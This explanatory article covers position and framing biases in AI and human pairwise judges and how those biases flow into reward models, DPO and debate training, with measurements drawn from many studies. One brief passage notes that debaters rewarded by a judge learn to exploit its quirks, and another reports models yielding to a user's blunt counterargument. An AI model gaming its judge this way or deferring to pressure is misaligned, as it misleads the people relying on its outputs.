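# How order and framing biases in pairwise judgments propagate into reward models and debate

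## What is a pairwise judgment, and how is order bias measured?

A pairwise judgment is a verdict on which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of AI systems collect many such verdicts, partly because it is easier to get people to compare two answers than to write a good one. The judge can be a person or another AI model. Developers then train the system on these verdicts so that it learns to produce answers like the ones judged better.

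This works only to the extent that the verdict depends on the answers, and verdicts often depend on other things too. Many judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last, so the same two answers can get opposite verdicts when they swap places. Researchers call this order bias or position bias, a systematic preference for one position regardless of which answer is in it. A judge's verdict may also shift with the wording of the question, the rating scale or the labels on the answers, which is called framing bias. Either error enters at the start of a series of training steps, and the later steps have no access to the page the judge saw.

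### From one request to a trained model

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a pairwise judgment. A user asked what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which appeared in the judge's prompt as Assistant A, gave three items that mostly repeated one another. Vicuna-13B, which appeared as Assistant B, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, read both answers and chose Assistant B. Zheng and colleagues used such verdicts only to rank chatbots, but they can also serve as training data.

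*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to turn verdicts into a preference dataset, which is a collection of labels. Each label records the request, the winning answer and the losing answer. It doesn't record the order in which the answers were shown, so a win due entirely to position looks the same as any other win.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that takes a request and a single answer and outputs one number, the score. Training adjusts the network until winners tend to outscore losers, so the Vicuna answer about bonds should end up with a higher score than the LLaMA one. The reward model is useful because it can score answers that no judge has read. Developers then use it to train the policy, the model that users will talk to. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning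 makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model the policy started as. A recent tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), still describes learning from preferences in these two steps.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave an AI judge a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". They then took the probabilities that the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescaled them to add up to one. The result, such as 0.6 and 0.4, is a soft label that indicates how strongly the judge preferred one answer, and the reward model learns to reproduce it. Because they had found position bias, mostly in smaller judges, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

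On a summarising task, human raters preferred the policy from this procedure to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the labels themselves, without a separate reward model. Each record pushes up the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. A label caused by position bias therefore affects the policy directly.

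The other variant is debate, in which two models argue for competing answers, often over several rounds, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. The judge compares two lines of argument instead of two finished answers. Order can affect the verdict in two ways, because one debater may speak first and one debater's text must come first on the page. If the verdict also serves as the debaters' reward, training teaches them to use whatever wins with that particular judge, including arguments that appeal to its quirks.

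### Putting numbers on a preference

Learning a reward model's scores from verdicts requires a rule that connects the two. The standard choice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is simplest to state in log-odds.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even chance has log-odds of 0, a 75% chance has about 1.1, and a 25% chance has about −1.1. The function σ (sigma) goes the other way and turns log-odds back into a probability:

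σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B is σ(d), where the quality margin d is A's score minus B's score. Equal scores give 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible.

The margin d reflects only this judge's assessment. A judge with terrible taste still has well-defined margins, and the mathematics does not correct them.

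The basic model has no place for order. Statisticians ran into that problem long before chatbots, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recount. In a taste test people may prefer a sample simply because it came first, and in sport the home team wins more often than its strength alone would predict. Davidson and Beaver dealt with both in 1977 by giving the first item, or the home team, a fixed advantage. In log-odds that advantage is a single number b, the order offset:

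A in the first slot: chance that A wins = σ(d + b)

A in the second slot: chance that A wins = σ(d − b)

A negative b means the second slot has the advantage. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this form to AI judges and gives each judge its own b.

If d is 0.5 and b is 1, the judge would pick A about 62% of the time without order bias. It picks A σ(1.5), or 82%, of the time when A comes first and σ(−0.5), or 38%, when A comes second. So the judge usually votes against A when it comes second, even though it would usually pick A without order bias. If d is 3 and b is still 1, A wins 98% of the time from the first slot and 88% from the second, so the likelier verdict is the same in both orders. The likelier verdict changes with the order only when b is larger than d in absolute value, so close pairs are the most vulnerable to order bias.

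Averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels the offset b and leaves the margin d, while halving their difference cancels d and leaves b. Order bias is unusual in that it can be isolated this way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) contrasts it with biases that attach to the answers themselves, such as a preference for length. A long answer is long in either position, so reordering the answers cannot separate the judge's preference for length from its opinion of the content.

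Measuring b does not require showing the same pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues prove a more general condition. For example, suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named answer always in the first slot. When the log-odds in favour of the first slot are added across the three comparisons, every quality score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the scores cancel and the sum is 3b. Showing the same pair in both orders is the shortest loop of this kind and by far the easiest to run.

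### The swap test

The swap test measures order bias by showing the judge the same pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge names a different answer after the swap. Position consistency, a standard measure used in *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), is the share for which it names the same answer. When the judge must choose a winner every time, the two add up to 100%.

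Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. On 60 pairs, it names the same winner in both orders. On 30, it picks the first slot both times, so it names A in one order and B in the other. On the remaining 10, it picks the second slot both times.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins twice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
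| First slot wins twice | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Second slot wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The flip rate is 40%, meaning that two pairs in five had no stable winner. The first slot takes 120 of the 200 verdicts, or 60%. A judge that favored neither slot would give it 50%. Someone who looked only at the first slot's share would see a mild bias and could easily miss how many pairs flipped.

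The slot share and the flip rate differ for two reasons. A consistent pair contributes one verdict to each slot, which pulls the share towards 50%. Flips towards the first slot also cancel flips towards the second in the share, whereas both count towards the flip rate. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20, the share would have been exactly 50% and the flip rate still 40%. A slot share does set a minimum for the flip rate, so a 60% share requires a flip rate of at least 20%.

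A real judge's preferences for the first and second slots can almost cancel out in its first-slot share. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had GPT-5-mini compare summaries of news articles, with the article at the top of the prompt. It picked the first slot in both orders on 15.4% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 11.7%, so its flip rate was 27% but its first-slot share was about 52%. By contrast, a table in *BayesJudge* (2026) shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs of summaries and the first slot in both orders on only one, so both the first-slot share and the flip rate would reveal the bias.

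Some protocols let the judge declare a tie, so a response can win in one order and tie in the other. The measured flip rate depends on whether this counts as a flip. When Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a tie option on the same summaries, outright reversals fell to 12.8% of pairs, but the model declared a tie in exactly one order for another 26.4%.

Swapping the order of two summaries cannot change which is better, so, as Zarei and colleagues point out, a judge that flips its verdict is wrong in at least one of the two orders. Consistency doesn't show that a verdict is right, because a judge that always picks the longer answer also passes the swap test.

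### Chance, order and wording

Some flips come from chance rather than position bias. AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so an undecided judge may give different verdicts on two identical prompts. Even a judge with no order offset would flip half the time on an evenly matched pair, just as two coin tosses disagree half the time.

Repeating identical calls gives a baseline for the flip rate. If order had no effect, swapping the summaries would reverse verdicts as often as identical calls disagree. Zarei and colleagues ran this check with the article below the summaries and no tie option. For GPT-4o-mini, identical calls disagreed on 1.6% of verdicts, while swapping reversed 45% to 47% of pairs, so chance explains almost none of its flips. For GPT-OSS-120b, which reasons before it answers, identical calls disagreed on 14.9% of verdicts and swapping reversed 21% to 26% of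 pairs, so noise could explain a good part of its flips.

Flips caused by chance should favour the two slots about equally. In the 100-pair example, 30 flips favoured the first slot and 10 the second, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 450 tries. Under the Bradley-Terry model with an order offset b, pairs that go twice to the first slot should outnumber pairs that go twice to the second by a factor of e^(2b), whatever the quality margins. A factor of 3 puts b at about 0.55, enough for the first slot to win 63% of the time between equally good answers. This estimate assumes that verdicts are independent and that one offset fits every pair. The second assumption is shaky because Shi and colleagues found that the same judge can favour the first slot on one task and the second on another. An even split may therefore be two opposite biases cancelling out,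 so the repeats are still worth running.

A judge can agree with itself across repeated runs and still favor one slot. A judge that always picked the first slot, for example, would agree with itself perfectly and score 1 for reliability. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges, including Qwen 3 8B, which scored 0.992 for reliability even though its slot share was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

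An analyst can also mistake measurable order bias for insensitivity to quality. The plain Bradley-Terry model has no term for order, so when it is fitted to verdicts from a judge with a strong order offset, the judge looks less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) gives an example with a true offset of 1. With the two orders mixed evenly, the better answer's chance of winning rises with the margin, for close pairs, only about 79% as steeply as it would for the same judge without the offset.

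"Flip rate" has more than one meaning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses it for the share of 50 repeated calls that went against the majority verdict, with the order shuffled from call to call. Both chance and order affect that number, so its average of 13.6% is not comparable with a flip rate from a swap test.

Framing bias needs a separate test, which keeps the answers and their order fixed and changes only the wording around them. It can be hard to tell apart from position bias. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs and the second on none. When they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, it favoured the first on 11% and the second on 29%, so much of the apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

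Layout can also change b. When Zarei and colleagues moved the article from above the summaries to below them, DeepSeek-V3.1 switched from favouring the first slot to favouring the second. An order offset measured with one prompt template may therefore not hold for the same judge with another.

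## How strongly does order sway AI judges and human raters?

Swapping the order of the two answers reverses about half of some AI judges' verdicts and very few of others'. This rate can also vary widely for the same judge when the prompt or task changes, so no single number describes how biased a model is. There is less evidence on people, mostly because researchers rarely ask a person to judge the same pair twice.

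### How often verdicts flip, and which slot gains

The most detailed recent measurements come from Zarei and colleagues (November 2026), who had four open-weight models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, then asked four AI judges to compare the summaries two at a time. At first, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, so they had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were close to a set length, which cut the longer summary's share to 57%. Each judge compared 1,200 of these length-matched pairs in both orders, once with the article above the summaries and once with it below. The table gives rounded percentages of pairs.

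| Judge | Article | Flips, no tie option | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | Reversals with tie option | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 53 | 52 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 33 | 7 | 26 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 28 | 11 | 17 | 24 | 14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | below | 46 | 10 | 36 | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 27 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 26 |
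| GPT-5-mini | below | 49 | 8 | 40 | 32 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 25 | 19 | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 24 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 13 |

Without a tie option, the judges flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. They mostly favoured the slot next to the article, which was the first slot when the article came first and the second when it came last. This pattern holds in seven of the eight rows, although in one of those seven GPT-OSS-120b's margin is a single point, too small to be meaningful.

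A tie option, which lets an undecided judge avoid picking a winner, lowered outright reversals in seven rows. But the judges often called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other, and if that also counts as an inconsistency, the total rose in six rows. The oddest case is DeepSeek-V3.1. With the article on top, it called a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its reversals still rose from 53% to 70%. GPT-4o-mini, with the article at the bottom, also hardly ever called a tie, yet this small change to the instructions turned its lean towards the second slot into a lean towards the first, raising its first-slot share from 37% to about 60%.

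Zarei and colleagues got the lowest inconsistency from a slower procedure in which the judge wrote a separate analysis of each summary, then compared the two on four criteria, with ties allowed. Total inconsistency was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared the same criteria with neither the analysis nor the ties. Much of this reduction came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. When GPT-4o-mini did name a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot both times in 42% to 51% of cases, about what coin tosses would give.

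*BayesJudge*, from October 2026, covers three judges on another set of news summaries. The prompt allowed them only a single letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The paper's position parameter is half the order offset b, so doubling its estimates gives a b of about −0.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two answers were equally good, these offsets would give the second one roughly 55%, 76% and 99% of the verdicts that weren't ties. The uncertainty range for DeepSeek V4 Flash's offset includes zero.

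The raw counts for GPT-4o-mini agree with its estimate. The model picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. Setting e^(2b) equal to 27/273 gives b of about −1.2.

*BayesJudge* also suggests that combining judges with different biases lets their order effects cancel. That can't work with these three because they all lean towards the second slot, though by different amounts. A panel of them reading every pair in one order would still have that bias.

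The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 is extreme, and it doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Haiku 4.5 compared answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite to 80 user requests, ten times in each order. The overall winner was the same in both orders. With an offset of −4.7, whichever model came second would have won unless the quality gap was enormous. This prompt differed in letting the judge write freely before its verdict, which could explain the result, but neither study isolates its effect.

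The unchanged winner rules out only a position bias large enough to overturn a fairly clear difference in quality, so Ayyagari's claim that it rules out position bias on this pair of models is too strong. Even a smaller bias would matter in the same paper's larger experiment, where the reference answer always comes first and the tested model's answer second, because it would directly affect every tested model's win rate.

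That larger experiment does give a lower bound on random flips. With the order fixed and the randomness setting at zero, two runs of the same judge disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts, depending on the judge and benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest order offset in *BayesJudge*, was the most repeatable judge in this experiment, at 0.13%.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) report larger and more varied data in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. In March 2026 they had three AI judges compare 27,734 pairs of chatbot answers, after removing requests that had an objectively correct answer. They randomly chose which answer came first and didn't repeat the comparisons with the order reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. With that many pairs, a judge with no order bias would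 almost always land within about 0.6 points of 50%, so chance is very unlikely to explain even the smallest of these preferences for the second answer.

If these judges had seen every pair in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have changed its verdict on at least 22% of them, GPT-5.1 on at least 6% and Gemini 3 Flash on at least 4%. The actual rates are probably higher.

Shi and colleagues' older survey of judges is the broadest, with over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges, mostly models from 2024. It shows that position consistency can depend as much on the task as on the judge. On MTBench, a set of general chat questions, consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On DevBench, which is about software development, it ranged from 23% for Claude 3 Haiku to 89% for Llama 3.3 70B, excluding one judge that rarely produced a usable verdict.

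All four Claude models in that survey favoured the second slot on both benchmarks, though only slightly in one case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured it in the 2026 studies, whereas Claude-v1 had strongly favoured the first slot in 2023. A company's models can evidently lean the same way for a while, but it would be risky to assume that the next one will too.

### Why close pairs flip most

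An order offset flips verdicts most often on close pairs. *BayesJudge* estimates that GPT-4o-mini has an offset of 1.14 towards one slot. If a judge with that offset must always pick a winner, the Bradley-Terry model gives the following flip rates.

| Quality margin d | Better answer's chance without order bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 31% |
| 3 | 95% | 15% |
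| 4 | 98% | 6% |

The judge is equally biased in every row, but the flip rate falls by a factor of ten because only the pairs change. A flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the judge, so someone can make a judge look good by choosing easy pairs.

Shi and colleagues report the predicted pattern. They measured the quality gap between two models as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and position consistency was lowest when that gap was small. The measure itself produces part of this pattern. They counted every flipped pair as a tie, and ties pull the win rate towards 50%, so a judge that flipped on every pair would show no quality gap, however different the answers were. But two evenly matched models could each win half the pairs consistently, which would give high consistency at a small gap. Shi and colleagues mostly didn't find this, so their result is still some evidence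 for the pattern.

Zarei and colleagues looked for the same effect with a different measure, a standard numerical score of how alike two texts are in meaning, and barely found it. Pairs whose verdict flipped when the order changed averaged 0.876, and stable pairs averaged 0.868. Pairs that judges called a tie in both orders were somewhat more alike, at 0.893 compared with 0.865 for pairs with a winner in each order.

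This doesn't contradict the Bradley-Terry account, because text similarity is a poor proxy for d. Two summaries can match almost word for word while one gets a crucial number wrong, and two very different summaries can be equally good. The pairs in the study were also all near-paraphrases of about equal length, so few may have had large margins. Zarei and colleagues conclude that judges rely on position when they can't tell which summary is better. That fits their results, but they had no human ratings to show which pairs were close in quality.

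### Have stronger models become more consistent?

In a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 named the same winner in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Many later judges have been more consistent.

However, the comparison overstates how much the later judges improved. Zheng and colleagues made their pairs deliberately hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions from the same benchmark, but they compared answers from 30 different models with those of the fairly weak Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's consistency was 82%, and easier pairs could account for most or all of that 17-point rise.

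Comparisons within one study are safer, but they give mixed results on whether newer or larger models are more consistent. On the chat questions used by Shi and colleagues, consistency rose from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku to 70% for the larger Claude 3 Opus and 82% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's models went from 70% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for GPT-4, then back to 76% for GPT-4o. In the summary study, GPT-5-mini flipped about as often as the older GPT-4o-mini (27% against 28% with the article on top, and 49% against 46% with it at the bottom), though GPT-5-mini was running at its minimal reasoning setting. GPT-OSS-120b, which reasoned for longer, had the lowest flip rate in both layouts, but it differs from the others in too many ways to attribute this to the reasoning.

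It seems that better models detect more of the differences between answers, which raises the margin d, while the offset b has not reliably shrunk. A better judge would then be more consistent on most pairs but still vulnerable to order bias on close ones. This is an inference, since none of these studies tracks both quantities across generations of one model. The studies also don't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

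### Causes inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in many layers, and in each layer it processes every word using information from other words, a step called attention. In nearly all current models attention is causal, meaning that this information can come only from earlier words. The model can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse, so swapping the answers changes which one the model can use when processing the other.

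Attention alone doesn't measure distance, so models add a position encoding that marks each word's position. The most popular kind, rotary position encoding, makes attention fade as two words get further apart. This gives an advantage to text near the end of the prompt, which is closest to where the judge writes its verdict.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace order bias to causal attention and rotary position encoding, because the network's other operations treat a word the same way wherever it appears. They argue that causal attention favours distant text, while rotary encoding favours nearby text. To test this, they gave Llama 3 a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They then blocked attention between documents while keeping the position encoding. This hurt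 performance most when the right document was near the beginning, and the remaining bias mostly favoured documents near the end. The test used a search task, so it supports their explanation of order bias in judging only indirectly.

Their remedy, PINE, changes both components without retraining the model. It lets the two answers attend to each other, so the model no longer processes only one in light of the other. Word order within each answer stays the same. PINE then replaces the answers' original positions. It calculates, without using position, how relevant each answer is to the text being processed, and treats the more relevant one as closer. None of these steps depends on which answer came first, so the output can't either, and Wang and colleagues prove this for the whole network. In their tests, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary judging. It also requires access to the model's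 internals, so people who can reach a judge only through a company's interface can't use it.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, PINE raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on reasoning questions from 78.9% with the answers in random order to 87.6%. Over the full benchmark, Llama's accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 77.4%, and Qwen 1.5 72B's fell by a point.

PINE's large gain on reasoning may be overstated. With ordinary judging, Llama 3 70B scored 87.8% when the better answer was always first and 80.3% when it was always second. A random mixture of the two orders should score near their average of about 84%, but the reported baseline is 78.9%, which is below both. Measured against 84%, PINE's gain is between three and four points. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, the same correction removes almost all of the gain, because the two orders average 73.2% and PINE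 scored 73.4%. PINE does make verdicts independent of order, but how much it improves their accuracy is less clear.

It also doesn't explain why a given judge leans towards one slot rather than the other. The Qwen 1.5 models all have causal attention and rotary encoding, but the version with 4 billion parameters leaned heavily towards the second slot, scoring 29.5% on the full benchmark with the better answer first and 76.6% with it second. The version with 110 billion parameters leaned towards the first slot, scoring 87.2% with the better answer first and 75.7% with it second. The two components make the computation depend on order, but size, training or both must help determine how order affects the model's choice.

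In the summary study, when the article came first, most judges favoured the summary nearest to it, even though that summary was furthest from the verdict. Closeness to the end of the prompt therefore can't fully explain the order effect. Closeness to the article might matter because judges have to check each summary against it, but this is a guess, since Zarei and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

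### Human raters

Order also affects human judgments. In taste tests that predate chatbot comparisons, people favoured the first sample. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of human comparisons from Nvidia, has a 5.1-point bias towards the later answer, which is similar in size to GPT-5.1's order bias and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Even unbiased raters could produce a tilt like this if a stronger model's answers appeared in the second slot more often. Randomly assigning the slots rules out that explanation, and so does a swap test. A tilt that remained after random assignment could still have several causes, such as fresher memory of the answer just read or a habit of clicking on one side of the screen.

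Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested both human raters and AI judges for order bias. The human raters also showed biases, but across the biases tested they were less affected than the AI judges were on average. Those AI judges were less steady than today's, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare with current ones.

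Other datasets can't show whether order sways human raters. Wedgwood and colleagues randomly reassigned the slots in their data after the humans had voted, so the "second answer" is often the one that the rater saw first. The raters preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time, but the result would be close to 50% however biased they were. *BayesJudge* includes an order parameter only for its AI judges. Its human labels come from scores that each rater gave to individual summaries, so they have no first or second slot.

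Human order bias is less often tested, and it may also be smaller. The net tilt in *HelpSteer2-Preference* is modest, but it doesn't show how often raters would flip their verdict if the order were swapped. Flip rates are hard to measure in people because a rater who sees the same pair an hour later may remember the earlier verdict and repeat it. Raters are also noisy. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which human assessors scored identical summaries inconsistently. A human flip rate, like an AI judge's, would therefore need a baseline from repeated judgments in the same order.

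Measuring the net tilt toward one position is much easier, because nobody has to judge a pair twice. A company that already shows answers in random order only has to record which one came first. With 10,000 comparisons, it could detect a tilt of about one percentage point.

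## How does the wording of the question change the winner?

The wording of a question can favour one of two answers whichever order they appear in, so swapping them does not remove this bias. A judge may choose differently if the prompt uses a different comparative word, gives the answers different names, or asks the judge to score them one at a time. Some of these effects are as large as the order effects in the previous section, but many of the experiments used simpler tasks than choosing between two answers to the same request.

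### Comparative words

The clearest evidence comes from questions with a known right answer. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) built 300 scenarios in which two people spend time or money, and a model must decide whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. They put each scenario into 14 prompts. Some prompts were neutral, while others asked a leading question, such as whether Person A spent more, or remarked that Person A often spends more. They then counted how often a model gave each possible answer in the scenarios where that answer was wrong.

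With neutral prompts, the six models rarely answered "equal" by mistake. When the prompt suggested equality, that error rate rose to as much as 94%. The models also tended to answer "more" or "less" when the prompt used that word. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, with error rates of at most 55% except when a remark hinted at equality. Letting the models reason in free text before answering reduced the effect.

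The result for "equal" is the most convincing. In the paper's examples, the leading question is about Person A, but the scoring compares Person B with Person A, so a model that wrongly answered "more" may just have mixed up the two people. Swapping them doesn't change whether they are equal, so a mix-up can't explain the 94%.

Asking "which is worse?" may not be a safe substitute for asking "which is better?". *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models on questions about social groups where the scenario gives too little information to choose, so the right answer is "unknown". Negatively worded questions produced about twice as much stereotyping as the others, averaged over the eight models. On a different benchmark, which counts harmful replies to open-ended prompts, the positive wording drew more harmful replies from all eight. Existing debiasing prompts lowered the average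 bias but often left the gap between wordings. Making the model consider the opposite wording and then revise its answer worked better, cutting the gap on the first benchmark by 92%.

Unlike those two studies, Yagubyan's test had a judge compare two chatbot answers. Some majority verdicts changed between two judge prompts of similar meaning. However, the test covered only ten questions, and one prompt also included an instruction to work step by step, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

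### Labels on the answers

Judge prompts usually call the answers A and B, and the letters stay with the slots, so whichever answer comes first is A. An ordinary swap test therefore measures a preference for the slot and a preference for the letter together. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, separate the two by changing the order and the letters independently. This allows four combinations, and the judge sees each pair in three of them. If the letter A adds t to an answer's log-odds and B takes t away, the log-odds that answer 1 wins are:

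| Position of answer 1 | Answer 1 is "A" | Answer 1 is "B" |
|---|---|---|
| First | d + b + t | d + b − t |
| Second | d − b + t | d − b − t |

The ordinary swap test compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, so the offset it measures is b + t. Averaging those two cells still gives d. But if the letter moves with the answer, so that answer 1 is "A" in both orders, the average of the left column is d + t, which still includes the preference for the letter.

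Adding the terms like this is a simplification, and Li and colleagues suspect that the biases combine in more complicated ways. They therefore fit a curve that converts the judge's raw probabilities into ones that agree across the arrangements. They had to prevent the fit from assigning 50% to every pair, which would make the judge perfectly consistent but unable to pick a winner.

Other labels carry information, or seem to, such as those that describe an answer's source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed the first answer's win rate by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. The judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so anyone auditing them would miss the effect. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 18-point change requires a label effect of at least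 0.36 in log-odds, enough to give the "expert" 59% of the verdicts between equally good answers.

### Separate scores, forced choices and ties

A developer can ask a judge to score each answer separately and then compare the scores, instead of asking which answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares the two methods using GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs. The separate scores, from 0 to 100, were tied on 59.8% of pairs. When GPT-5 saw both answers and could choose A, B or a tie, it chose a tie on only 3.9%.

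Most of those extra choices were good. On pairs where the scores tied but one answer was better according to the reference labels, GPT-5's direct choices were right 78.5% of the time. Landesberg also found that direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the possible gain over picking at random, compared with 21.1% for scores. Both figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

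The number of ties depends far more on the scale than on the judge. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 15,406 answers in five formats. Accept-or-reject verdicts left a tie for the best answer on 77% to 78% of requests, compared with 40% to 47% for scores from 0 to 100. The judges gave mostly multiples of five, so the longer scale was much coarser than it looks. When answers tied for best, the winner was picked at random. Gondara and colleagues also used one judge's results to select a tenth of the requests, each with its best answer. The selections from two formats overlapped by only 2% on average, but the researchers could not detect a difference between the models trained on them.

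*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a serious drawback of direct comparison, which has looked better so far. The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers and told a model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style without changing the facts. The rewrite changed the winner in about 35% of direct comparisons and in about 9% of cases when judges scored the answers separately. Some of those pairs may have been so close that any rewrite would have changed the result.

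A second experiment avoids that problem. The judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and a program confirmed that both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs, but when they compared the answers directly, they called a tie on 2% to 7%.

These results fit with Landesberg's. Seeing two answers together seems to make a judge respond to smaller differences, whether or not they relate to quality. That helps when one answer is slightly better and hurts when the answers differ only in style. Preference datasets probably contain many pairs of both kinds, so I don't expect either format to always be safer.

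Judges may not call a tie even when they can. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges assessed claims with evidence on both sides and could return a neutral verdict, but they often ruled for one side even after listing the evidence themselves. Most of the one-sided verdicts came right after the judge had written down the opposing evidence, although the share was lower for the two open-weight judges (27 of 58 and 13 of 37).

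### A counterargument from the user

How persuasive an argument is can also depend on who seems to be making it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one condition, they presented the reasoning as the user's reply. In the other, they showed the model its own answer and the alternative together and asked it to choose the more accurate one.

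Seven of the eight models adopted the alternative argument more often when it came from the user than when the two arguments were presented side by side. GPT-4.1 adopted it 36.2% of the time when it came from the user and 26.5% when the arguments were side by side. For Llama-4-Maverick, the rates were 65.1% and 40.6%. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, with rates of 37.6% and 46.1%.

Switching was often correct, because about half of the models' original answers were wrong. Models were slightly better at switching in the right cases when they compared the two answers side by side. They then adopted the alternative 24.6 percentage points more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 21.1 points when the alternative came in the user's reply.

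Tone mattered even more than the setting. The models accepted an alternative answer 24.1% of the time on average when a neutral request asked them to assess it and gave only its letter. They accepted it 84.5% of the time when the reply was a blunt "The answer should be C", which gave no more reasoning. The neutral version also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis, and a model may take the blunt version as an instruction, so part of this gap could come from models following instructions.

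### Human raters

There is little evidence on how rewording affects people's judgments. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 people using two pairs of reworded prompts. Participants rated how harmful a helpful reply to each prompt would be, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, and the change was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs.

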